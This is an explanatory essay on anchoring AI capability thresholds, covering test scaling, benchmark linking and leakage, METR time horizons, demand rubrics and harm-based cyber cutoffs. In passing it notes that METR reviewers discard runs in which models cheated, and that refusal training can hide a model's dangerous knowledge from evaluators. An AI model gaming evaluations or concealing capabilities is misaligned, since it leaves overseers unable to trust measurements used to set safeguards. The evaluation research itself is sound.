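In educational testing, a norm-referenced scale compares a test taker with a population, as a percentile does, while a criterion-referenced scale describes what the test taker can do, as a driving test does. Most capability thresholds are criterion-referenced. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, wants evaluators to report a capability that, unlike a raw score, doesn't change with the mix of easy and hard tasks.

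Norm-referenced scales become unstable when the population changes, and the population of AI models changes quickly. If the models of 2024 average 50 points on a test and those of 2026 average 80, with a standard deviation of 10 in both years, then a model that scores 60 is one standard deviation above the 2024 average and two below the 2026 average. A cutoff set at one standard deviation above average rises from 60 points to 90, so a 2026 model that scores 85 falls below the new cutoff despite being 25 points above the old one.

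Even the ranking can depend on which models are compared. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared ways of scoring AI models on programming contests. One method averaged each model's percentiles across problems. Under that method, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of all pairs.

Item response theory accounts for question difficulty, but it doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), some researchers have based difficulty on human performance and others on the performance of a population of models. The second method makes difficulty depend on which models took the test.

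*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) examines a scale meant to be criterion-referenced. A score of 0 means a person can do none of the tasks in a domain, and 1 means they can do all of them. A score of 0.62 is supposed to mean 62% of mastery. The scale therefore has two anchors, one for the origin and one for the unit, and both seem to depend only on the tasks.

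Choi tested this in simulations. One split a bank of 40 questions into an easier and a harder half, and estimated scores separately from each. The test takers got 72% right on the easier half and 28% on the harder half. If the scale measured mastery of a given set of tasks, their estimated scores should have been much higher on the easier half. Their average estimated score was 0.499 on the whole bank, 0.503 on the easier half and 0.497 on the harder half. These shifts are at most 1.5% of the spread of the scores.

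In the other simulation, Choi kept the questions the same and changed the population. A group of 200 test takers, whose true abilities never changed, took the test among increasingly able people, and Choi re-estimated the questions' difficulties each time. The scores of the 200 moved by 69% of the spread. Ordinary item response theory did about as badly, with 71%.

This happens because the estimation method assumes a distribution of abilities between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. When people get most questions right, the method estimates that the questions are easy and leaves the average ability unchanged. In practice, the population therefore set the scale, even though 0 and 1 are defined only in terms of the tasks. Choi's remedy is to estimate the difficulties once and hold them fixed for every later group.

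Choi also tested whether the scale was more accurate than item response theory and found no overall gain. The case for the scale is that someone can check a claim like "62% of mastery of these tasks" and find it wrong, which is also what distinguishes an anchor from a label.

Even two sound anchors don't determine what the scores between them mean. Choi fitted the scale to old data from the American law school admission test. A person with a score of 0.20 should answer 55% of the questions correctly, and one with 0.50 should answer 78%, so someone halfway up the scale can answer much more than half of the questions. Choi compares this with early thermometers, which had two agreed fixed points but whose reading midway between them depended on the substance in the tube.

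Dong and colleagues' own scoring method shows how this could affect a cutoff. They give each task a baseline, which scores 0, and a reference performance by a person or an expert program, which scores 1. For quantities such as speed, they use logarithms:

score = log(J/B) / log(R/B)

where J is the model's result, B is the baseline and R is the reference. If the reference runs four times as fast as the baseline and the model's program runs twice as fast, the model scores 0.5. On a linear scale with the same two anchors, it would score (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. With a cutoff of 0.4, the model is above the threshold by one formula and below it by the other. Dong and colleagues prefer logarithms because the score then doesn't depend on the unit, and because successive improvements add up: two doublings of speed earn twice the credit of one. Those are good reasons for choosing a formula, but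 they don't show that equal gains are equally dangerous.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Evaluators can't use the same questions forever, because questions leak and become too easy as models improve. To keep the same scale, they have to link each new test to the old ones. Test makers in education usually do this by repeating some of the old questions in the new test.

Suppose one evaluator fits a scale to the models of 2025, and another fits a scale to different models on a newer test in 2026. Each sets the average capability of its own models to zero. Two questions appear in both tests. Their difficulties are 1 and 2 on the old scale, and −0.5 and 0 on the new one. If the questions have not become easier, the difference must come from the scales. The gap between the questions is 1 on the old scale and 0.5 on the new one, so to convert a new value to the old scale, we double it and add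 2. A model at 0.8 on the new scale is at 3.6 on the old one. If the units were known to be equal, one repeated question would be enough. Real tests repeat many more because every estimate of difficulty contains some error.

Like matching percentiles, linking only passes on the meaning that the old scale already had.

AI developers often repeat too little of their testing from one model to the next for the results to be linked. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents that seven companies published alongside their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the agent benchmark results came from the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and surrounding software as a result for the company's previous leading model. Dong and colleagues recommend scoring against dated anchors that stay fixed.

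Two tests can also share test takers instead of questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided large benchmarks into sets of at least 100 questions and estimated the difficulties in each set separately. They could then put the difficulties on a common scale because every model had answered every question. AI models suit this method better than people do, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change between tests, while a pupil retested a year later has learned some things and forgotten others. The method fails if the developer has withdrawn the model or changed it without changing its name.

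Question difficulties estimated from old models may also fit new ones less well. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on 2,998 models from before May 2024, then gave short tests to 322 later models. On a scale where models range from about −3 to 3, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, modestly higher than the 0.084 they found when they divided the models at random. However, they measured the error against estimates from the full set of questions, so a change that affected the whole set equally might not have shown up.

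A rotating bank of questions combines both kinds of link. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, had nine reference models attempt every question 40 times. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results and held those estimates fixed when testing new models. If a new model is too capable for the existing bank, their program searches for questions the model gets right about half the time. The nine reference models then attempt these questions, which puts the new questions on the old scale.

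This works less well the further the new model's ability exceeds that of the reference models. Suppose the best reference model has an ability of 2, and the program finds two new questions with difficulties of 7 and 9. The reference model would pass the first about 0.7% of the time and the second about 0.09%. In 40 attempts it would probably fail every time on both, so the results wouldn't show that one question is two units harder than the other. Wang and colleagues state that their fixed bank depends on the reference models covering the range of ability of the models that people want to test.

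Adding stronger reference models over time would extend the scale's range, but each new model would be linked to the scale through earlier ones, so errors could accumulate. If each link has an independent random error of 0.1, the total error after nine links is about 0.3. If all nine are off by 0.1 in the same direction, it is 0.9. Rankings of current models might still look correct, because the error would shift all of them together relative to a threshold set at the start.

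### Questions that become easier for some models

Repeated questions link two tests properly only if they are as hard for the new models as they were for the old ones. They are easier for a new model if the answers were in its training data. Educational testers use the term "differential item functioning" when a question is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance in Ordinal*, show that this brings back the freedom to shift and stretch the scale, which the anchors were supposed to remove. Changes in how easy the questions are for one group can exactly offset a shift in that group's abilities, and changes in the questions' slopes can offset a stretch. If a new generation of models does better on every question by 1 unit of log-odds, the answers fit both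 the explanation that the models are 1 unit more capable and the explanation that they are no more capable but every question has leaked.

A question known not to have changed would make it possible to separate a gain in capability from changes in the other questions. Without one, Wallin and Huang favour the explanation in which the fewest questions changed. Suppose a new model's log-odds are higher than an old model's by 0.5 on eight questions and by 2 on the other two. The explanation with the fewest changes is that the new model is 0.5 units more capable and two questions leaked. But if eight questions had leaked instead, the same model would gain 2 units on those eight and 0.5 on the other two. The same rule would then wrongly imply that the model was 2 units more capable and that two questions had become harder.

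Wallin and Huang developed their method for questionnaires and applied it to a personality test. They warn that its results should be treated with caution when changes affect a large share of the questions. This is a realistic worry for a public benchmark, because a developer that collects some of the questions from the internet may well collect them all.

Training can also make questions harder. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about dangerous biology, all of those questions will seem harder for that model than for its predecessors. An evaluator who assumes that their difficulty hasn't changed will underestimate what the model knows. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but refusals could hide a dangerous ability. Evaluators can keep some questions secret to use as anchors, but running them on a company's servers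 still sends them to the company, and secrecy doesn't prevent refusals.

### Test scores and adult lives

Economists who study childhood face a similar problem, because children's test scores have arbitrary scales and don't show how much a skill matters later. *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) addresses this by tying skills to adult outcomes, such as years of schooling.

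For example, children who score 10, 20 and 30 on a test might go on to complete 11, 12 and 16 years of education on average. The two gaps in score are equal, but the second corresponds to four times as much extra schooling as the first. Researchers can replace each score with the average schooling of the children who got it. This in effect gives every score its own anchor, so it works even if the test is only ordinal and the size of the gaps between scores has no meaning.

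*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examined an American survey in which the gap in reading scores between Black and white children seemed to grow during the first years of school. Rescaling the scores in plausible ways that preserved their order reversed the growth. In another survey, it greatly reduced the growth. In a 2018 paper, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school.

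Later work found that seemingly harmless choices of scale can distort the conclusions of such research. Many researchers had reset the scale of skills at each age. *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation* (Agostinelli and Wiswall, 2016) argued that this can bias estimates of how skills develop. For example, if the average skill is set to zero at both age five and age seven, the scale can't show how much the children learned in between. *Normalizations and Misspecification in Skill Formation Models* (Freyberger, 2021) found that with a popular formula for how skills and parental investment combine, some of the usual choices of unit restrict the results. Merely changing the units of the data could then change the recommended investments.

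Adult outcomes are imperfect anchors. A scale based on earnings may space the same children differently from one based on schooling, so someone has to decide which outcome matters. A child who takes a test at seven also may not finish their education for another fifteen years, so researchers have to use data on people who were children long ago and assume that the same scores still lead to the same outcomes.

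## Human performance as an anchor

An evaluator can time people on the same tasks that AI models attempt. METR uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

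### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

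METR then gives the model a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of computing budget. This leaves a list of successes and failures, each paired with the time people needed for the task. The model's speed doesn't affect its horizon, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

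Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes, a reflects how well the model does overall, and b is the amount that the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose a is 4.14 and b is 0.6. The log-odds are zero, which means a 50% chance, when log₂(t) is 4.14/0.6, or 6.9. That makes t about 120 minutes, so the model has a 50% horizon of two hours. The curve predicts success on about 64% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon.

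A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the horizon can't tell which tasks are in which group.

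### What the hours add to a ranking

A policy could set a cutoff at a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and people who had never seen the test would have some idea of what the cutoff meant. An Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 150 has no such meaning by itself.

The claim that a model's horizon is above two hours also stays true under every change of scale that undermined the claim that X is above 160. The horizon depends only on success rates and human times. Renumbering the models' capabilities changes neither, whether by a shift, a change of unit or some other order-preserving transformation. Nor does adding stronger models to the ranking.

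The claim can also be shown to be wrong, which an anchor requires. If METR timed more people and found that its two-hour tasks take four hours, it would have to raise the horizons of models that succeed at about half of them. In effect, each timed task is an anchor. With enough of them along the scale, an evaluator doesn't need to assume that the intervals of capability are equal, just as the dairy could use an unevenly marked thermometer because it needed only the reading at 72 degrees.

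But tasks that take people an hour must be roughly equal in difficulty for AI. Otherwise, a cutoff in hours of human time defines a model's capability only vaguely, even if the human times are measured precisely.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. People had typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

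In the fuller of their two statistical models, a form of item response theory, each task has its own difficulty. They estimate it from the AI systems' results, the task's human time, and its family of similar tasks. They then relate difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that can't fall as human time increases. A system's horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success, averaged over tasks of that length, is one half.

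They also accounted for how repeated runs by one system on one task tend to end the same way. All the runs agreed in 83% of cases, but would have agreed in only about 60% if they had been independent, as METR's simpler curve in effect assumes. Six runs on one task therefore contain less information than six runs on different tasks.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that took a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took 3 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

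To check that this wasn't an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. Both of their statistical models did better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems whose horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same results. The gain for most individual systems was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the case for the new curve depends on the pooled results.

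The flat stretch matters a good deal when choosing a cutoff. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human time outside the flat stretch, but by only 0.05 inside it. If a model improves by 0.2 in log-odds, a two-hour horizon rises by a third of a doubling, to about two and a half hours, while a two-minute horizon rises by four doublings, to about half an hour.

A 10-minute cutoff would therefore be a bad trigger for safeguards, because a small measurement error could put a model on the wrong side of it. A model would need almost the same capability to reach a 5-minute cutoff as a 25-minute one. A two-hour cutoff works better, because a model's horizon can't move far from two hours unless the model gets noticeably better or worse at the tasks.

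Leading models' 50% horizons passed half an hour some time ago, but stricter standards give shorter horizons. The model with a 50% horizon of two hours had an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. That is inside the flat stretch, where the true curve might cross 80% almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After a shift and a change of unit, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their own horizons matched METR's less well. METR's straight line may therefore have measured general ability on these tasks but converted it into minutes somewhat inaccurately in the flat stretch. If so, the published horizons are better evidence about the relative positions of models than about the minutes.

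### Whose hours they are

Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty, but they assumed that METR's tasks resemble real work and that its human times are sound. Critics dispute both assumptions.

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long a professional who already knew the project would take. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's peers.

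*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. METR treats each task's time as exactly known. Allowing for random error in the times widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error affecting all the times together would be more serious. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. This would shift every model by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, leaving their order and most of the trend over time intact.

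METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but the people who gave up on a task might have needed longer than those who finished. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR may also have used more skilled people for its harder tasks, in which case an hour near the top of the scale represents more work than an hour near the bottom. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

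The tasks also differ from ordinary work in several ways that Witkin lists and METR acknowledges: a program marks every answer, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require the model to use resources sparingly. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's results suggest.

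The relationship between human time and AI success also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found broadly similar trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Anyone setting a 40-hour cutoff therefore has to specify which kinds of task it covers.

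Human time may be the wrong measure in some fields. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time predicts success well overall on METR's software tasks, so it is a reasonable anchor for software, but it is unproven in fields such as laboratory biology.

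### Too few long tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need tasks that the model fails. As models improve, METR is running out of such tasks. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of how much more it could do.

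For example, suppose a model succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. If its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its horizon is about 28 hours. If they fall by 0.3, it is about 101 hours. Results on shorter tasks help estimate the slope, but nobody knows whether it stays the same for tasks longer than eight hours.

METR has already enlarged the suite once. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set of tasks, and most fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 40-hour cutoff would have exceeded that limit, as did two of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The suite could still show that a model's horizon was well above two hours.

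In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Those longer times are estimates. Timing several professionals on a job that takes weeks is expensive, so the anchor is likely to rest more on judgement at the task lengths the leading models have now reached.

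Some of the new tasks compare models with people without using time. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can't be converted into hours, but they show that a model can have a long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark and still lack good judgement.

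Difficulty may also level off again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty will continue past the longest current tasks, which take about 30 hours. If tasks that take a person a month were hardly more difficult than those that take a week, a model might progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones with little real improvement, and checks that assume a straight line wouldn't detect this.

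### Converting an index into human time

Timing people is slow, and METR has measured far fewer models than the ECI covers. If the index predicted horizons well, researchers could use it to estimate the horizon of a model that METR has not tested.

Ho and colleagues took the models for which they had both a capability estimate C and a METR horizon. They fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of these models and used the rest for checking. The line explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85) and gives

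horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

They don't state the unit beside the formula, but it must be minutes, as four models show:

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon in minutes, based on METR's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 | 4 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 40 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

In the last column, the figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Lee, the o3 figure from Kwa and colleagues, and the GPT-5 figure from METR. The close match confirms the unit, but it isn't an independent test of the formula, because some of these models may have been used to fit it. Lee gives three hours for GPT-5, almost exactly what the formula predicts, so METR's own figures also depend on which version of its analysis is used.

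The conversion solves the problem of the arbitrary starting point. Suppose someone adds 1 to every capability, so that GPT-5 has 3.65. Refitting the line gives

horizon = exp(3.69C − 8.27)

because 4.58 + 3.69 is 8.27. GPT-5's horizon is still 181 minutes. The constant has absorbed the shift, and a change of unit would alter the 3.69 in the same way. Even the exponential scale, which changed the relative sizes of the gaps between models, gives the same horizons if the formula changes to match. If S is e^C, the horizon is about 0.0103 × S^3.69, which is again 181 minutes for GPT-5.

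A cutoff set as a time horizon can also be converted into a capability score. A horizon of two hours corresponds to a capability of 2.54, or about 147 on the published index. If Epoch AI renumbered the index, the cutoff would still be two hours, but its index score would change.

The conversion is not very precise. An error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by about 45%. The spread among the paper's top ten models corresponds to only a factor of about two in horizon, and the formula leaves some of the variation unexplained. It puts o3 just below a two-hour cutoff and GPT-5 an hour above it, but with this much error, placing o3 below the cutoff would be little better than a guess.

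Combining many benchmarks did help. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict horizons from single benchmarks. Of their 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.97 for FrontierMath. But only about ten models had results on both FrontierMath and METR's tasks, and high correlations are easy to get from so few models.

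The conversion carries over any errors in METR's human times, as well as METR's focus on software. A model could raise its ECI by improving at mathematics or vision, and the formula would then give it a longer horizon on software tasks even though it might be no better at them. The formula is also unreliable outside the range of models used to fit it. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and give a horizon of 17 weeks at that level, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4. That is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so anyone stating a cutoff in weeks would need to specify which kind.

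### Rating what a task demands

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts them all on a single scale, but a task may take a long time because it requires rare knowledge, difficult reasoning, or just a lot of reading. Evaluators can instead rate each of these demands separately.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) presents 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and its "volume", which depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

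The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and five people rated a sample of the same questions. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. They then discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues caution that the human ratings aren't a gold standard, because no true levels exist to compare them with.

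A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand has a higher level. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an ability estimated with ordinary item response theory, this number also doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

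A profile of 18 abilities could suit a threshold that requires several skills. Suppose a task demands level 4 in logical reasoning and level 1 in natural science, and a model is at level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in science. The model will probably fail because its reasoning is too weak, and its knowledge of science doesn't make up for that. Zhou and colleagues tested predictions for 15 language models based on the tasks' rated demands. On new kinds of tasks and new benchmarks, these predictions were more accurate than predictions from methods that learn directly from the text of the questions.

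Researchers wrote the descriptions that define the levels, however, so level 4 in reasoning may not be as hard to reach as level 4 in knowledge. The original rule of thumb was that a tenth as many people should reach each level as reach the one below. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check this against the world's population.

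### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B, the base, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers started with results from five sources, including international school tests, a British health study and an open collection of reasoning puzzles called ICAR. They then gave language models each question, the share of the sample who got it right and a description of the sample, and asked them to estimate how the world's population would do. The models had to allow for differences such as age, schooling, language and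 health.

The estimated bases differed widely between demands:

| Demand | Estimated base | How many times rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about 1 |

A policy that required safeguards at level 4 for every demand would therefore set very different standards for different demands. With a base near 1, people are about as likely to succeed on level 4 questions as on level 2 questions, so a question's level is almost no guide to human performance. METR's scale has a similar defect between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher-rated questions even seemed easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few examples.

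They report that, after calibration, current AI's level relative to people is higher in knowledge than in other abilities. They defend using people as a reference by comparing it to defining a unit of length as the average human foot. Once the unit is fixed, people can use it to measure anything, including other feet.

It is less clear whether the researchers have fixed the unit well. They checked the method by giving language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asking them to estimate the results of the whole sample. On ICAR this worked well, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points and correlations above 0.92. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points and the correlations were between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83 with those of the whole TIMSS sample,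 so by this measure the language models' adjustment made the estimates worse.

Even the good result on ICAR is limited evidence. Each subgroup was part of the sample that the language model had to predict, and that sample differs from the world population. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. They hope that better models and more data will reduce them.

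Thresholds for dangerous capabilities make the sampling problem worse because very few people have those capabilities. If one person in 100,000 can find a certain kind of software flaw, a random sample of 5,000 people will probably contain nobody who can. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the language model. A skill can also be rare without being difficult. If 8 million people speak a language, 99.9% of the world can't answer a simple question about its grammar, but a model trained on enough text in that language will answer it easily.

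This raises the more general question of whether the same tasks are hard for people and for models. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that language models can solve very difficult university mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic. Romero and colleagues reply that human and AI errors do correlate when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, citing experiments on addition and anagrams as well as METR's results. That seems right as a general tendency, but a correlation over a whole test doesn't guarantee that human difficulty predicts AI results near a particular cutoff, as the flat stretch in METR's data shows. An evaluator would have to plot AI results against human difficulty near the cutoff and check that models still do worse on tasks that people find harder.

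### Expert-level work and danger

With a sound human anchor, an evaluator could justifiably say that a model matches an expert at a certain kind of work. AI models have already passed experts on some tests without general agreement that this made them dangerous, though people often treat "expert level" as a threshold. Romero and colleagues note that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, while leading models score 85% to 88%. The test consists of written science questions, and answering them better than a chemist doesn't show that a model can do a chemist's laboratory work.

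A model can also be dangerous well below expert level. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. This is a reasonable way to define difficulty, but a criminal who wants to break into a thousand poorly protected businesses may need only a model with a one-hour time horizon and enough money to run it a thousand times.

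The success rate that matters may also differ from 50%. An attacker who can try again without being caught doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. With a 10% chance on each attempt and ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65%. On METR's tasks, repeated runs tend to end the same way, so retrying would often help less. If one failed attempt would alert the victim, an attacker would want a success rate much higher than 50%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, which would also have to be very short.

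Matching an expert is a threshold only if expert-level work is what creates the danger. This may be true of finding new flaws in well-defended software, if few people can do it and attackers are short of such people. An evaluator could then find out how long the work takes those people and use that time as the cutoff. But if attackers instead lack materials or access, a model could match the best experts in the field and add little to the danger.

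## Harm as an anchor

Expert-level work may not add to the danger, so an evaluator can instead start from the harm. This means deciding how much harm would be intolerable, then estimating how the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do would change as AI models improve. The cutoff is the capability at which the estimated harm reaches that limit.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind each year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a yearly total of $100 million. With the help of AI, they would attempt 1,200. If the limit on additional harm is $50 million a year, the total may not exceed $150 million, so the success rate may not exceed 12.5%. Suppose also that the success rate rises linearly with the model's score on a certain hacking test, from 10% at a score of zero to 15% at a score of 100%. The success rate then reaches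 12.5% at a score of 50%, which is the cutoff.

Renumbering the test scores would not move any model across the limit, because the line relating scores to successful attacks would change to match. But the evaluator has to know that line and all the other numbers in the calculation.

Other industries use such limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Setting such a limit for AI means weighing possible harms against benefits, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to do that. They add that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize accepting whatever risk its new model poses. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates.

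### Putting a price on cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the method to cyberattacks. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as

harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They do this for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and add up the extra harm that AI would cause.

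Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with global spending on security. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They divide the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack and choose values of N, P and h to produce that total, so the values for each kind of attack are not independent evidence.

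Anterola and colleagues measure capability with a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. No model completed the whole attack before April 2026. That month, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, compared with 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation. They use this success rate as P for the extra attacks that AI would enable on large companies.

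For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies each year, of which each success costs $4 million, and they assume that AI adds 10% more attempts. At Mythos Preview's success rate, the extra attempts would cost

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, the additional harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API, an interface that lets outside software call it. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a limit of $1 billion, taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. They acknowledge that the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The law refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes added up over a year.

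They describe all their parameter values as "author-calibrated priors for illustration", meaning that they chose provisional figures to show how the method works. They advise against using the figures without independent validation to decide whether to release a model.

### Solving for the cutoff

The calculation can be run backwards to find the cutoff. With everything else at its central value, the additional harm in billions of dollars is

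additional harm = 49.9 + 30R

where R is the model's success rate on the range. Setting this equal to 1 gives an R of about −1.6, but a success rate can't be negative. Even a model that failed every attempt would be far above the limit, because nearly all of the 49.9 comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, which the range doesn't measure. With a limit of $1 billion, these figures therefore give no cutoff on the range at all.

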